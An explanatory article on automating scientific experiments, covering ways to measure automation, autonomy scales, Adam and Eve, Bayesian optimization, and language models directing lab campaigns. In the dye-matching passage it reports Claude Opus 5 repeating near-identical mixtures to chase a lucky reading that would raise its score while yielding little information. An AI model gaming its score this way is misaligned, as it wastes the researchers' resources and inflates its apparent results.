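# How far scientific experiments can be automated, and why total automation may be unreachable

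## What is claimed, and how the automation of an experiment is measured

A scientific experiment is a planned intervention made to learn from its result. For most of the history of science, people thought of the question, mixed the solutions, read the dials and interpreted the results themselves. Over the past half century, machines have taken over a growing share of this work. Robots move liquids and powders, instruments log their own readings, and software picks what to try next. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results, and machines run it. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory whose users submit experiments and receive data over the internet.

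People who work on these systems disagree about where the trend ends. Optimists predict that machines will carry out a growing share of experiments, until they carry out most or all of them, and that each experiment will cost almost nothing. The first prediction could come true without the second, since robots could run every experiment in a field and still be extremely expensive.

The price claim usually appears in a mild form. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) expects machines to make science faster and cheaper, but he led the team that built the first robot scientist and is not a neutral source. Pharmaceutical Technology, a trade publication, reported in March 2026 that an executive at a company selling automated laboratories expects falling data costs to draw more attention to rare diseases. Fox and Martens (2026) come closest to "nearly free" in *Automated Biomedical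 Research Laboratories*, where they observe that automated services typically have high fixed costs and low marginal costs per sample. If a laboratory spends F a year on its machines and m on the materials for each sample, and runs n samples a year, each sample costs F/n + m. This cost approaches m when n is very large, but a laboratory that runs only ten samples a year still pays F/10 + m for each.

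The counterclaim is that the automated share will approach a limit below 100 percent but never pass it. One reason comes from Alexander Tobias, a researcher formerly at the MITRE Corporation, which runs research centres for the US government. Tobias told Pharmaceutical Technology that autonomous laboratories handle routine tasks well, but that reprogramming them for novel work takes too long to be practical, which may leave people a lasting role. In the same article, Tobias says that some developers may be approaching the highest grade of laboratory autonomy. Both statements can be true because a machine can be almost independent at one kind of work and useless at another, so the automated share depends heavily on which work is counted.

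### The steps of one experiment

An ordinary experiment in yeast genetics might begin with the question of whether a certain gene encodes an enzyme that yeast uses to make lysine, an amino acid. A biologist who suspects that it does designs a comparison between a strain that lacks the gene and a normal strain, each with and without an added nutrient, in enough copies to even out chance differences. To prepare, she thaws and grows the strains and mixes the media. She executes the experiment by putting cells and media into the small wells of a plastic plate and placing the plate in a warm incubator. An optical reader measures growth by sending light through each well at regular intervals, because a denser culture blocks more of it. She analyzes the readings by turning them into growth curves and testing whether the curves differ. She then interprets the result, considering whether the difference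 supports her suspicion or whether something else could explain it. Her answer suggests the next question, and the cycle starts again.

Machines are strongest in the middle of this sequence. Plate readers take the measurements and software fits the curves. Robots can also do the preparation and execution if someone has set them up for that kind of experiment. But a machine can carry out a command without the experiment being done properly. *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pump may run as instructed while nobody knows what volume came out. Even the top grade on the scale of hardware autonomy described in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) leaves restocking, resetting and maintenance to people.

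Counting only the eight steps of the textbook cycle above misses two other jobs, which Beal and Rogers call configuration and curation in *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (2020). Configuration connects the output of one step to the input of the next. Curation puts protocols (the exact sequences of steps), inventories and background knowledge into a machine-readable form. Beal and Rogers found useful automation within every phase of engineering organisms, but connecting the phases and curating the information were still slow and largely manual at the time.

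Automation has since advanced in design and interpretation. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (November 2026) describes a software agent connected to a real instrument that separates a chemical mixture and weighs its molecules. The task was to find the best oxidant for a reaction. The agent ordered the measurements, interpreted the signals, flagged samples that the equipment had failed to transfer, and named the best oxidant and the best amount of it. An independent calculation from the same data gave the same ranking. The agent could not change the campaign's limits, which researchers had approved beforehand, and nothing could run until researchers enabled the campaign.

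People remain in charge at both ends of the cycle. King writes that present systems usually work in domains that people chose, with instruments, materials and permitted actions largely settled in advance, and that they rarely determine which problems are important. So in the yeast experiment, the biologist supplies the question, and a machine can today do everything from design to interpretation if this kind of experiment is common enough that someone has built the machine.

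### Four ways to count

The automation share is the fraction of experimental work that machines do, and it depends heavily on the unit used to count the work. For example, a hypothetical laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a year. Of these, 900 belong to two routine kinds, for which it owns a robot, and the other 100 are spread over eighteen rare kinds. A routine experiment takes one hour of work. Machines spend 54 minutes on the six steps from design to interpretation, and a person spends six minutes setting the question and keeping the robot stocked. A rare experiment takes 20 hours. Machines spend two hours on two steps, measurement and analysis, and people do the rest.

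| Unit | Done by machines | Total | Automation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments (machines do all six middle steps) | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Steps | 5,600 | 8,000 | 70% |
| Working hours | 1,010 | 2,900 | 35% |
| Kinds of experiment | 2 | 20 | 10% |

An enthusiast who says this laboratory is 90 percent automated and a sceptic who says it is 10 percent automated can both be right.

A rising automated share is weak evidence that human work is disappearing, unless the share is measured in hours and the total number of hours stays the same. Suppose the laboratory doubles its routine work to 1,800 experiments and changes nothing else. The share by experiments rises to 95 percent and the share by working hours to 48 percent. Yet people now work 1,980 hours instead of 1,890, and machines have taken over none of their tasks. The share by kinds stays at 10 percent, and it falls as soon as somebody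 invents a new kind of experiment that no robot can do.

### Three possible futures

Under full automation, the share of the work done by machines reaches 100 percent at some date and stays there. In an endless approach, it keeps rising toward 100 percent but never reaches it, because each advance automates only part of the work that is left. Under a ceiling, it levels off well below 100 percent, for example at 70 percent, because machines cannot do some of the work.

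It is hard to tell from early data whether the automated share of the work will keep approaching 100 percent or level off at a lower ceiling. If the share rises from 20 to 60 percent in ten years, both patterns fit. The unautomated remainder may be halving every decade, from 80 points to 40, in which case the share reaches 80 percent after twenty years and 90 percent after thirty. Or there may be a ceiling at 70 percent, with the distance to it shrinking to a fifth every decade, from 50 points to 10, in which case the share reaches 68 percent after twenty years and just under 70 percent after thirty. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the remaining tasks are ones that nobody has got round to automating or ones that share some property that makes them hard to automate.

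At least for the average experiment, full automation differs less than it seems to from automation that gets ever closer to 100 percent without reaching it. A laboratory that is 99 percent automated is for most purposes an automated laboratory. The difference matters when the last one percent is a bottleneck, a step whose slowness limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. The degree of automation can also depend on whether it is measured by individual experiments or by kinds of experiment, since the automated share of experiments could approach 100 percent while the automated share of kinds stalls at a fraction of that.

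### The first machines to run their own experiments

King credits the computer scientist Jan Żytkow and his colleagues with the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system, in 1990. Whether they were first depends on what counts as AI. Tobias and Wahab rate two earlier machines as self-driving laboratories. One, from 1982, adjusted its own solvent mixture to separate chemicals better, and the other, from 1988, used a robotic arm to improve reactions.

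Zytkow, Zhu and Hussam (1990), in *Automated Discovery in a Chemistry Laboratory*, connected a discovery program called FAHRENHEIT to an electrochemical cell. The cell detects traces of copper, lead and cadmium by applying voltage pulses to a sample and recording the current, which peaks at a different voltage for each metal. FAHRENHEIT varied the height of the pulses, located the peaks and looked for equations that describe how they shift. In one 50-minute run, it collected 2,320 data points and found six regularities. Its equations matched those of human researchers within experimental error, and one minute of its data analysis replaced more than a day of a research assistant's work. People spent months installing the system, prepared the samples and occasionally intervened. They also had to apply the findings of one study to the next. For example, the program could determine how many measurements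 a drop of mercury in the electrode would withstand before its surface deteriorated, but it could not act on that finding.

FAHRENHEIT looked for patterns in numbers, whereas the robot scientist Adam started from explicit hypotheses about yeast genes. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) described Adam's forerunner, which worked on a well-known part of yeast metabolism. Its software reconstructed known facts, and its method of choosing experiments was competitive with human choices. The method cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. That system was a proof of principle, and King and Benway (2006), in *Robot Scientist*, presented its successor as the first fully automated one. The *Supporting Online Material* to the team's 2009 paper also describes the 2004 machine as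 semi-automated.

Adam went into service at Aberystwyth University at the end of 2005. Its task was to find the genes that encode "locally orphan" enzymes, which yeast is known to have but whose genes nobody has identified. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the procedure. The software took an orphan enzyme from a logical model of yeast metabolism, looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis. To test it, Adam grew a strain without the gene beside a normal strain, with and without nutrients that the missing enzyme should affect, and compared the growth curves. It could start up to 1,000 such experiments a day, and a typical one ran for four days.

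The yeast experiment described earlier is a simplified version of one that Adam ran. In all, Adam produced 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes, and its measurements supported 12 of the hypotheses. *The Automation of Science* reported the result in 2009.

People did a lot of work before the first cycle and more after the last. According to *Rusty C3PO*, a University of Cambridge news item on the project, two Cambridge biologists helped build the model of metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the media and growth conditions. The team also corrected the model by hand wherever it noticed conflicts in the data. While Adam was running, someone had to supply strains and consumables and remove waste. Adam could run for a few days without help, but its builders thought it wise to keep a technician nearby.

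The team verified three of the conclusions with conventional bench experiments, purifying the proteins and testing directly whether they did the enzyme's job. Six more already had support in the literature. This agreement is good evidence that the method works, though it also means the six were not new. Adam probably reached the wrong conclusion about one of the 20 hypotheses. All 11 nutrients in the test had the predicted effect on growth, but the gene is known to help regulate other enzymes, which could produce the same pattern. A person found this alternative explanation by reading the literature. Adam's software could not have taken it into account because its model did not include enzyme regulation.

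Sparkes and colleagues, who built the robots, did not consider them cost-effective compared with human scientists, but they expected the price to fall as laboratory automation spread.

Eve, the successor, screened drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes its three modes. Eve tested compounds from a library one after another against a biological target, retested the promising ones at several doses, and then learned which chemical structures were associated with activity and picked further compounds, 64 at a time. The targets were yeast strains in which the team had swapped a yeast gene for its counterpart from a parasite. Engineering each of these tests took about one person-month and $15,000. Eve had no equipment for making chemicals, so in its learning mode it could only choose among compounds already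 in stock.

Eve's best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound studied as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. In follow-up tests, the parasite's enzyme was 1,000 times as sensitive to the compound as the human enzyme. When Williams and colleagues searched for known drugs with a second use, they ran Eve in its first two modes, through a library of about 1,600 approved drugs. The finding therefore appears to owe more to robotics than to the machine's choice of experiments, although writers often cite it as a success for intelligent selection.

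### Autonomy levels, and why they disagree

Researchers grade such systems by autonomy level. Beal and Rogers borrowed the idea from the car industry, whose levels of driving automation run from 0 to 5, and most later scales for laboratories derive from theirs. Beal and Rogers distinguish automation, in which a machine takes over actions from a person, from autonomy, in which it also handles an open and changeable environment on its own. The table compares the six levels in King with the five that Tobias and Wahab use for self-driving laboratories.

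| Level | King | Tobias and Wahab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI serves as an ordinary computing tool; people supply questions, experiments and conclusions | (the scale starts at 1) |
| 1 | The system does one bounded task, such as analysing data | Machines assist with set tasks, such as dispensing liquids |
| 2 | The system links several tasks; people select, approve and pass information along | Software takes on some intellectual work, such as drafting a protocol |
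| 3 | The system runs a closed loop inside a question and a range of experiments that people have fixed | The machine runs whole cycles and needs people only for anomalies; the minimum for a self-driving laboratory |
| 4 | The system forms its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses in a broad domain; people set goals, resources, ethical limits and review points | The machine writes protocols, runs and analyses experiments, and revises hypotheses that people first gave it |
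| 5 | The system finds important problems, invents concepts and methods, and needs nobody in the discovery process | The machine does the entire scientific method; people set high-level goals and keep it supplied |

The same level number means different things on Tobias and Wahab's scale and on King's. A laboratory that pursues high-level goals set by people is at level 5 on Tobias and Wahab's scale but roughly level 4 on King's. Tobias and Wahab place Adam at level 4, as do Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*. King gives Adam no level, but Adam runs a closed loop inside a question fixed in advance, which is King's definition of level 3.

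Scales of laboratory automation differ in how much weight they give to physical handling and to decision-making. In some cloud laboratories, for example, robots do all the handling while a remote scientist decides on every experiment. Fox and Martens place such a laboratory at level 3 on their scale of 0 to 5. It can hardly exceed level 2 on King's scale, because people still select the experiments, and Tobias and Wahab do not count it as a self-driving laboratory at all. One remedy is to grade hardware and software separately. In a two-part scheme that Tobias and Wahab also report, a laboratory needs at least grade 2 in both to earn an overall level 4, so a laboratory whose software makes no decisions cannot reach that level, however capable its robots are.

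Raters also disagree about individual machines. A mobile robot at the University of Liverpool moves around an ordinary laboratory and operates the instruments there. Tobias and Wahab rate it level 3, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* rates it level 4. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders, gets level 4 from Tobias and Wahab and level 5 from *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), a proposal for grading large shared facilities. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) places all self-driving laboratories at level 3 and suggests that requiring full autonomy may be too strict. A headline about a laboratory reaching "level 5" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who assigned the rating.

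These grades measure how independently a system works inside its domain, not how wide that domain is, so none of them is an automation share. King insists on reporting autonomy separately from generality, reliability and scientific significance, because a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial work. Fox and Martens add that a dependable level 2 installation may be worth more to a shared facility than a fragile level 4 prototype. In the invented laboratory above, the robot for the two routine kinds of experiment could rise from level 3 to level 4 without changing the share by kinds. Wang and colleagues propose measuring autonomy over entire research campaigns instead, for example by the range of tasks a system covers and the cost of the interventions it needs. That would come closer to measuring what the dispute about a limit is about.

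Beal and Rogers treat the range of tasks as a separate axis. In 2020 they likened the robot scientists Adam and Eve to cars still driving on a closed test course that had taken considerable investment to set up. Their comparison with cars does not extend to the range of tasks, because roads are similar enough that a good solution for one car serves many, while every laboratory has its own goals, protocols and equipment. They concluded that high autonomy in their field is a problem to be solved "not once but countless times".

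## How software chooses the next experiment, and how much that saves

The cost of a scientific result is roughly the number of experiments behind it times the price of each. Robots can lower the price, and good selection software lowers the number. The robot scientist Adam chose experiments to test hypotheses about genes, but most self-driving laboratories since then have only searched for the settings, such as temperatures and concentrations, that give the best value of a measurable property, such as the yield of a reaction. Almost all of these laboratories use a method called Bayesian optimization, as Adesiji, Wang and colleagues found in *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2025), a review of how many experiments such software saves.

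### One round of Bayesian optimization

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends the method for problems in which each trial takes minutes or hours and fewer than 20 variables need adjusting. At the start of each round, the software fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. For every untried setting x, the model gives a predicted result μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which indicates how far off the prediction may be. Because the model assumes that similar settings give similar results, its uncertainty is small near settings the laboratory has already tested and large far from them.

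A scoring rule then combines prediction and uncertainty into one number for each setting. If the software always chose the highest prediction, it could get stuck near its first good result. If it always chose the most uncertain setting, it would spend much of its budget on poor ones. A common compromise is expected improvement, the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, where a result that falls short counts as zero. Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, give the formula:

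EI(x) = (μ(x) − b) · Φ(z) + σ(x) · φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − b) / σ(x)

Here b is the best result so far, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

Suppose a laboratory wants to raise the yield of a reaction. Its best result so far is 70 percent, and three candidate settings remain.

| Candidate | Predicted yield μ | Uncertainty σ | z | Expected improvement |
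|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.17 |
| B | 66 | 10 | −0.4 | 2.30 |
| C | 60 | 5 | −2.0 | 0.04 |

The score of B is (66 − 70) × 0.345 + 10 × 0.368 = 2.30. B wins even though its predicted result is below 70 percent, because it has about one chance in three of beating that figure and could beat it by a lot. A rule that ignored uncertainty would have picked A.

The robot now runs B, and the software adds the result to its data and refits the model. Suppose A and C are too different from B for its result to change their predictions. If B yields 78 percent, that becomes the new best result. A's score then drops from 2.17 to less than 0.001, and the software will probably look for further gains close to B. If B yields only 58 percent, the best result is still 70 percent, and the robot runs A next.

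### The size of the saving

Adesiji and colleagues describe two ways to compare such a method with a reference method. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the reference method needs to reach a certain result, divided by the number the new method needs. The enhancement factor is the new method's best result after a given number of experiments, divided by the reference method's best result after the same number. If random choice takes 60 experiments to reach a yield of 80 percent and Bayesian optimization takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6. If random choice has reached only 64 percent after 10 experiments, the enhancement factor at that point is 80/64, or 1.25.

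The review covers 42 studies with 63 benchmarks. Its acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. In their conclusions, Adesiji and colleagues describe the median as an average sixfold gain over random sampling. That is slightly generous, because only 19 of the 33 factors they list use random choice as the reference, and the median of those 19 is 5. The others compare Bayesian optimization with an evenly spaced grid, another algorithm or people. Only seven of the 33 come from physical experiments run for the comparison. Most of the rest come from simulated campaigns, in which the software looks up each experiment's result in a table of old data.

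The acceleration factor tends to rise with the number of variables, largely because random choice gets much worse. If good results occupy a tenth of the range of each variable, random choice needs an average of 10 tries to find a good result with one variable and 10,000 with four. Bayesian optimization slows down less because it uses every result, good or bad, to estimate the results at neighbouring settings.

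But the number of variables doesn't reliably predict the gain in any particular case. Among the four-variable tasks that use random choice as the reference, the acceleration factor ranges from 2 to 100. Demir and colleagues compared random choice with Bayesian optimization on 921 alloys of iron, cobalt and nickel. Random choice needed 462 experiments on average to find the alloy that most strongly rotates the polarization of reflected light, while Bayesian optimization needed about 8, an acceleration factor of 55. Finding the alloy that best resists demagnetization took an average of 448 experiments with random choice and 92 with Bayesian optimization, a factor of about 5. The alloys, variables and method were the same in both searches. The gain was smaller in the second because resistance to demagnetization depends on composition in a more complicated way.

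The acceleration factor also depends on which result researchers choose as the target. A self-driving laboratory called BEAR searched for the toughest version of a mechanical structure, and its search was compared with a grid of 600 designs. The acceleration factor was 18 when the target was the best result on the grid, but 56 when it was the best result BEAR reached within a time budget.

Enhancement factors are much smaller, usually between 1 and 2. When software is compared with random choice, the factor cannot exceed the best possible result divided by the median result. If the best settings yield 90 percent and the median setting yields 60, even a perfect method scores at most 1.5. The advantage usually peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 for four variables. Random choice then gradually catches up, because the order of the experiments matters less as a laboratory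 tries more of the possible settings.

### Why a sixfold saving is not a sixfold gain in discovery

Chemists do not choose conditions at random, so a comparison with random choice overstates what a laboratory gains by letting software choose instead. Direct comparisons with people are rare. In one simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimization needed 10, which gives the factor of 1.3 at the bottom of the range. In a larger test, 50 expert chemists competed with the software to improve the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the software had overtaken them on average. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. This is good evidence that experts are better at the start and that the software is better at a long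 search among fixed options.

The options in that contest were fixed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the data on this reaction, lists 4 bases, 12 ligands, 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures, or 1,728 combinations. People chose these options and decided that the reaction's yield was worth improving. The software could find the best of the 12 ligands, but it could not suggest one that wasn't on the list.

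Acceleration factors usually leave out the experiments that people run beforehand to find workable ranges for the variables. If a team needs 20 of these whichever method it uses afterwards, and one method then takes 60 experiments and the other 10, the totals are 80 and 30, and the factor falls from 6 to 2.7. The preliminary experiments are a smaller share of the work in a long campaign, but they may be most of it for a kind of experiment that the team runs only once.

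Running fewer experiments can take longer if they have to be done one after another. Adam could have run 60 randomly chosen yeast experiments side by side in four days, the usual time for one. Ten well-chosen experiments would have taken 40 days if each choice had depended on the previous result. Laboratories often compromise by choosing experiments in batches, as Eve did, but then the software has to choose the whole batch before any of that batch's results are available.

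Scientists may also find the best settings without learning much about why they work. According to *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials*, most self-driving laboratories tune processes well but give limited insight into the physics that connects how a material is made with how it behaves. The article proposes a second type, whose main purpose would be to collect data for understanding materials. An acceleration factor would be a poor way to judge such a laboratory's success, because it measures only progress toward a target.

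### Information per unit of cost

One alternative is to measure how much a laboratory learns relative to the cost of its experiments. *Return on Experiment* (2026) defines this as ΔI/C, where ΔI is the information gained and C is the cost. The gain can be the reduction in the model's average uncertainty over all possible settings, or the improvement in its predictions of results that researchers have held back from the model. The cost includes time, reagents, money, environmental impact and computing.

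This measure counts informative failures. Suppose a $50 experiment raises the best yield from 70 to 71 percent and reduces the average variance of the model's predictions from 100 to 95. A second experiment, starting from the same model, costs $200 and yields nothing, but it shows that a family of catalysts is useless and reduces the variance from 100 to 60. The first experiment provides 0.1 units of information per dollar and the second provides 0.2. An enhancement factor would count only the first experiment.

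The information term is the weak point. An overconfident model will show a large drop in uncertainty even when it has learned little, so the proposal requires laboratories to report how well the model's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. The measure also covers only the settings that people have put into the model. A surprise that revealed an important missing variable might be very valuable, yet it could increase the model's uncertainty and receive a negative score.

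### Choosing between cheap and costly measurements

Software that takes cost into account can also choose how to measure. Many properties have a quick, rough test and a slow, accurate one. Suppose the quick test costs $10 per material and the accurate one $100. Measuring 100 materials accurately would cost $10,000. If the quick test can reliably rule out 80 of them, testing all 100 quickly and the remaining 20 accurately costs $3,000. If it can rule out only five, the total is $10,500, which is more than using the accurate test alone. The review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) likewise concludes that, in general, cheap measurements help when they reveal enough about the costly ones to justify their price. *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues, 2024) offers guidelines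 for deciding when this is the case.

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, July 2026) proposes an AI agent that would reduce both the number of experiments and the cost of measuring their results. The agent would use the scientific literature and past results to suggest promising conditions, such as the temperature, acidity and feeding for cells that produce antibodies, and would discard any conditions that the laboratory cannot carry out. It would also predict an expensive measurement from cheap ones, and order the expensive one only when the prediction is too uncertain.

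Their examples for this second part come from 3D-printed metal. A quick hardness test can stand in for a test of tensile strength, in which a machine pulls a sample until it breaks, because the two properties usually rise together within a family of alloys. But a part with hidden pores may pass the hardness test and still snap. The agent has to recognize when the hardness test is misleading, which is hard if it cannot detect the pores. The design has no results yet. Hur and Lee are still building the metal laboratory and plan to compare the agent's choices of experiments with those of people, random choice, a grid and ordinary Bayesian optimization.

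*LABO* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a related method, in which guesses from a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, replace some experiments. A statistical model treats the real result of an experiment as a scaled version of the guess plus a correction. If more than 75 percent of the uncertainty about the result at a setting comes from the correction, the guess is a poor guide there, and the software requests a real experiment. Otherwise it uses the guess.

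On six benchmark tasks, this method found better solutions than ordinary Bayesian optimization and three other methods that use language models, with the same number of real experiments. When Chen and colleagues replaced the language model's guesses with random numbers, the search was slower and ended with a worse result, so the language model contributed real knowledge. Dividing the work this way also makes sense because a wrong guess does little harm as long as the statistical model can detect it.

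### When a language model makes the choice

Some researchers go further and let the language model choose the experiments. GPT-5, for example, has directed a series of experiments on protein production. Whether this saves experiments depends heavily on the task. Demir and colleagues gave five language models a list of candidate materials and the results so far, and asked them to pick the next one to test. The table shows the average number of experiments before each method found the best candidate. The last column gives the range from the best language model to the worst.

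| Property (number of candidates) | Random choice | Bayesian optimization | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of reflected light (921) | 462 | 8 | 23–111 |
| Resistance to demagnetization (921) | 448 | 92 | 195–290 |
| Strength of steel (312) | 159 | 43 | 44–88 |
| Deformation in an electric field (81) | 40 | 18 | 14–28 |

Every language model beat random choice on every task, without any special training. But Bayesian optimization was best on three of the four tasks, and on the first by a wide margin. The language models were also sensitive to irrelevant details. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, rarely chose a steel beyond the first 100 on the list, although the order was random. When Demir and colleagues showed it 20 steels at a time and then had it choose among the winners, the average number of experiments it needed fell from 88 to 33, fewer than Bayesian optimization needed.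 The same change made Gemma 4 much worse at finding the alloy that resists demagnetization.

Akke and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven chemical and biological datasets to investigate why such models fall short. None beat the best statistical method on average. To find out how much the models' knowledge of chemistry helped, the researchers disguised some tasks by replacing the chemicals with unrelated words, such as car brands and birds. Knowing the real task saved about one batch of experiments out of ten, but the benefit varied a lot, and the knowledge was occasionally harmful.

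The main problem was that the models kept choosing candidates too similar to those in the list of past results, even though exploration came up in 92 percent of their written reasoning. When Akke and colleagues removed this list and gave a model access to the results only through a statistical tool, it explored more widely. Its overall score did not clearly improve, perhaps because some tasks reward a local search.

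A newer language model did better in a physical laboratory. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, had a robot mix red, yellow and blue dye with water to match how strongly a target mixture absorbs light. Claude Opus 5 needed 10, 23 and 11 experiments to match three targets. Bayesian optimization needed 21 and 34 for the first two and had not matched the third after 48. They ran each method only once per target, so luck may explain part of the difference. The starting points also differed. Bayesian optimization began with 12 random mixtures, as its designers had specified, while Claude began with an equal mixture of all four liquids and then tried each liquid alone.

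Claude still used statistical models. It wrote its own code to fit several types of curve to the data and switched between them as results came in. It had access to a package for Bayesian optimization but never used it for that purpose. Claude mainly replaced the specialist who would otherwise write the optimization code and choose its settings. This could matter more for automation than the saving in dye, because every new kind of experiment needs such preparation. The three campaigns cost about $21 in language model fees, or 14 cents per experiment.

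Claude took 19 seconds on average to choose each experiment and Bayesian optimization took 16, while the robot needed about four and a half minutes to mix and measure each sample. An instant decision would therefore have shortened each round by only about 6 percent. Once Claude had concluded that the remaining error was only measurement noise, it also wasted some of the robot's time by repeating almost identical mixtures to try for a lucky reading, which could improve its best score but provided very little new information.

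Qin and colleagues had decided beforehand which dyes to use and what counted as a match. Their instrument measured light at only three wavelengths, and mixtures that agree at those three can differ at others. For the second target, the best mixtures from the two methods both met the criterion but were visibly different colours.

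## How robots carry out experiments, and what still stops them

Mixing four liquids, as in the dye experiments above, is easy for a robot. Most experiments need more ingredients, more instruments and more preparation. In February 2026, the AI company OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger campaign, which aimed to make a protein more cheaply. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed tens of thousands of biochemical mixtures, and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston tested them.

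Biologists usually make proteins by putting DNA into living cells and growing the cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, they instead break open bacteria and use the liquid from inside, called lysate, which still contains the machinery that builds proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The ingredients affect one another in ways that are hard to predict, so finding a good recipe takes many experiments. The test protein in this campaign glows green, so it is easy to measure how much a mixture has produced.

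### From design to data

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, GPT-5 planned experiments one plastic plate at a time. Each plate had 384 small wells. Each of 78 different mixtures went into four wells, and the remaining wells held control reactions and known amounts of the green protein for calibration.

Each design was a file that specified the volume of every ingredient in every mixture. A program checked the file against fixed rules about the layout of the plate, the number of copies, the ingredients in stock and the volumes the machines can dispense. Some designs failed this check, so GPT-5 produced twice as many as the team needed. In the first three rounds, a second language model, told to act as a senior scientist, graded the valid designs to help choose among them. Its grades did not clearly predict which designs would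 do well.

Other software then turned the chosen designs into instructions for the robots. Ginkgo employees had already written the protocols, and each design only filled in the details. The team did not let GPT-5 write protocols because they wanted to spend the campaign exploring biochemistry instead of debugging robots.

In Ginkgo's laboratory, each cart carries one instrument and a robotic arm, and a track moves plates between the carts. A dispenser first put 2 microlitres of a basic solution of salts and amino acids into each well. A machine that moves tiny droplets with sound waves then added the ingredients that differed between mixtures, for which 11 microlitres were reserved. The final additions, 2 microlitres of DNA and 5 of lysate, brought the total to 20 microlitres.

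An optical reader confirmed that the lysate and the calibration protein were present, and the plate usually went into an incubator at 30°C for 20 hours. Machines then diluted the mixtures and measured how brightly they glowed. Software compared the brightness with that of the calibration wells to calculate the yield in grams of protein per litre and returned the results to GPT-5 for the next round.

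According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse the data and propose new experiments. Even with the 20-hour incubation, six rounds would take only about a week if all the plates in a round could run at once, but the campaign took six months. Each round had between 32 and 146 plates, and people had to prepare the materials and also repeatedly improved the procedure.

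Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the six rounds had a fundamental design flaw. In one, GPT-5 tried to make room for more ingredients by changing a volume that should have been fixed. Scientific American describes what appears to be the same incident, in which the design called for a negative amount of water and Ginkgo's technicians ran it anyway, at a slightly larger total volume. The team then added a rule to the checking program. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every mixture, so no protein formed. The robots ran that plate without trouble, since the program could check whether the machines were able to make a mixture but not whether the mixture made sense.

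### What people did

Smith and colleagues write that human intervention in the experiments was mostly limited to preparing, loading and unloading reagents and other supplies. This is a fair description of the robots' daily operation, but people also did a lot of other work on the project. The table shows how many Ginkgo employees are credited with each job in the paper. Some did more than one job.

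| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Writing the robot protocols | 2 |
| Writing the checking program and the link between GPT-5 and the laboratory | 4 |
| Building the DNA | 7 |
| Preparing the lysate | 8 |
| Preparing solutions of the other ingredients | 5 |
| Loading and unloading the machines, and doing experiments by hand | 8 |
| Monitoring the laboratory remotely | 6 |

People also fixed problems that GPT-5 could only point out. In its first-round notes, GPT-5 criticized the large differences between copies of the same mixture, with standard deviations that could exceed 40 percent of the average. Ginkgo's staff diluted some solutions so that the droplet machine could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that tended to form solid particles. They tested the new solutions by hand. The typical variation then fell to 17 percent.

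GPT-5 also suggested many ingredients that the laboratory did not stock. The team had it rank its suggestions and bought the ones that were for sale. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not sold commercially, so the team had to do without them.

### Who deserves credit for the saving

The cheapest recipe produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the $698 of the best published recipe. Olsen, Copeland and colleagues published that earlier recipe in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (2026), after releasing a first version of the paper in August 2025.

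A litre of Olsen's mixture cost $1,676 and yielded 2.4 grams of protein. A litre of the new mixture cost about $1,283 and yielded 3.04 grams. The higher yield alone would have reduced the cost per gram to $551, and the cheaper mixture accounts for the rest of the saving.

The mixture was cheaper mainly because it contained less lysate and DNA, which made up more than 90 percent of the cost of Olsen's recipe. The other ingredients in Olsen's recipe cost only $143 per litre in total, so at least $250 of the $393 saved per litre must have come from using less lysate and DNA. But GPT-5 does not appear to have chosen the smaller amounts, because Ginkgo's standard protocol kept the amounts of lysate and DNA the same in every mixture. GPT-5 contributed by finding other ingredients that gave a high yield with less lysate and DNA.

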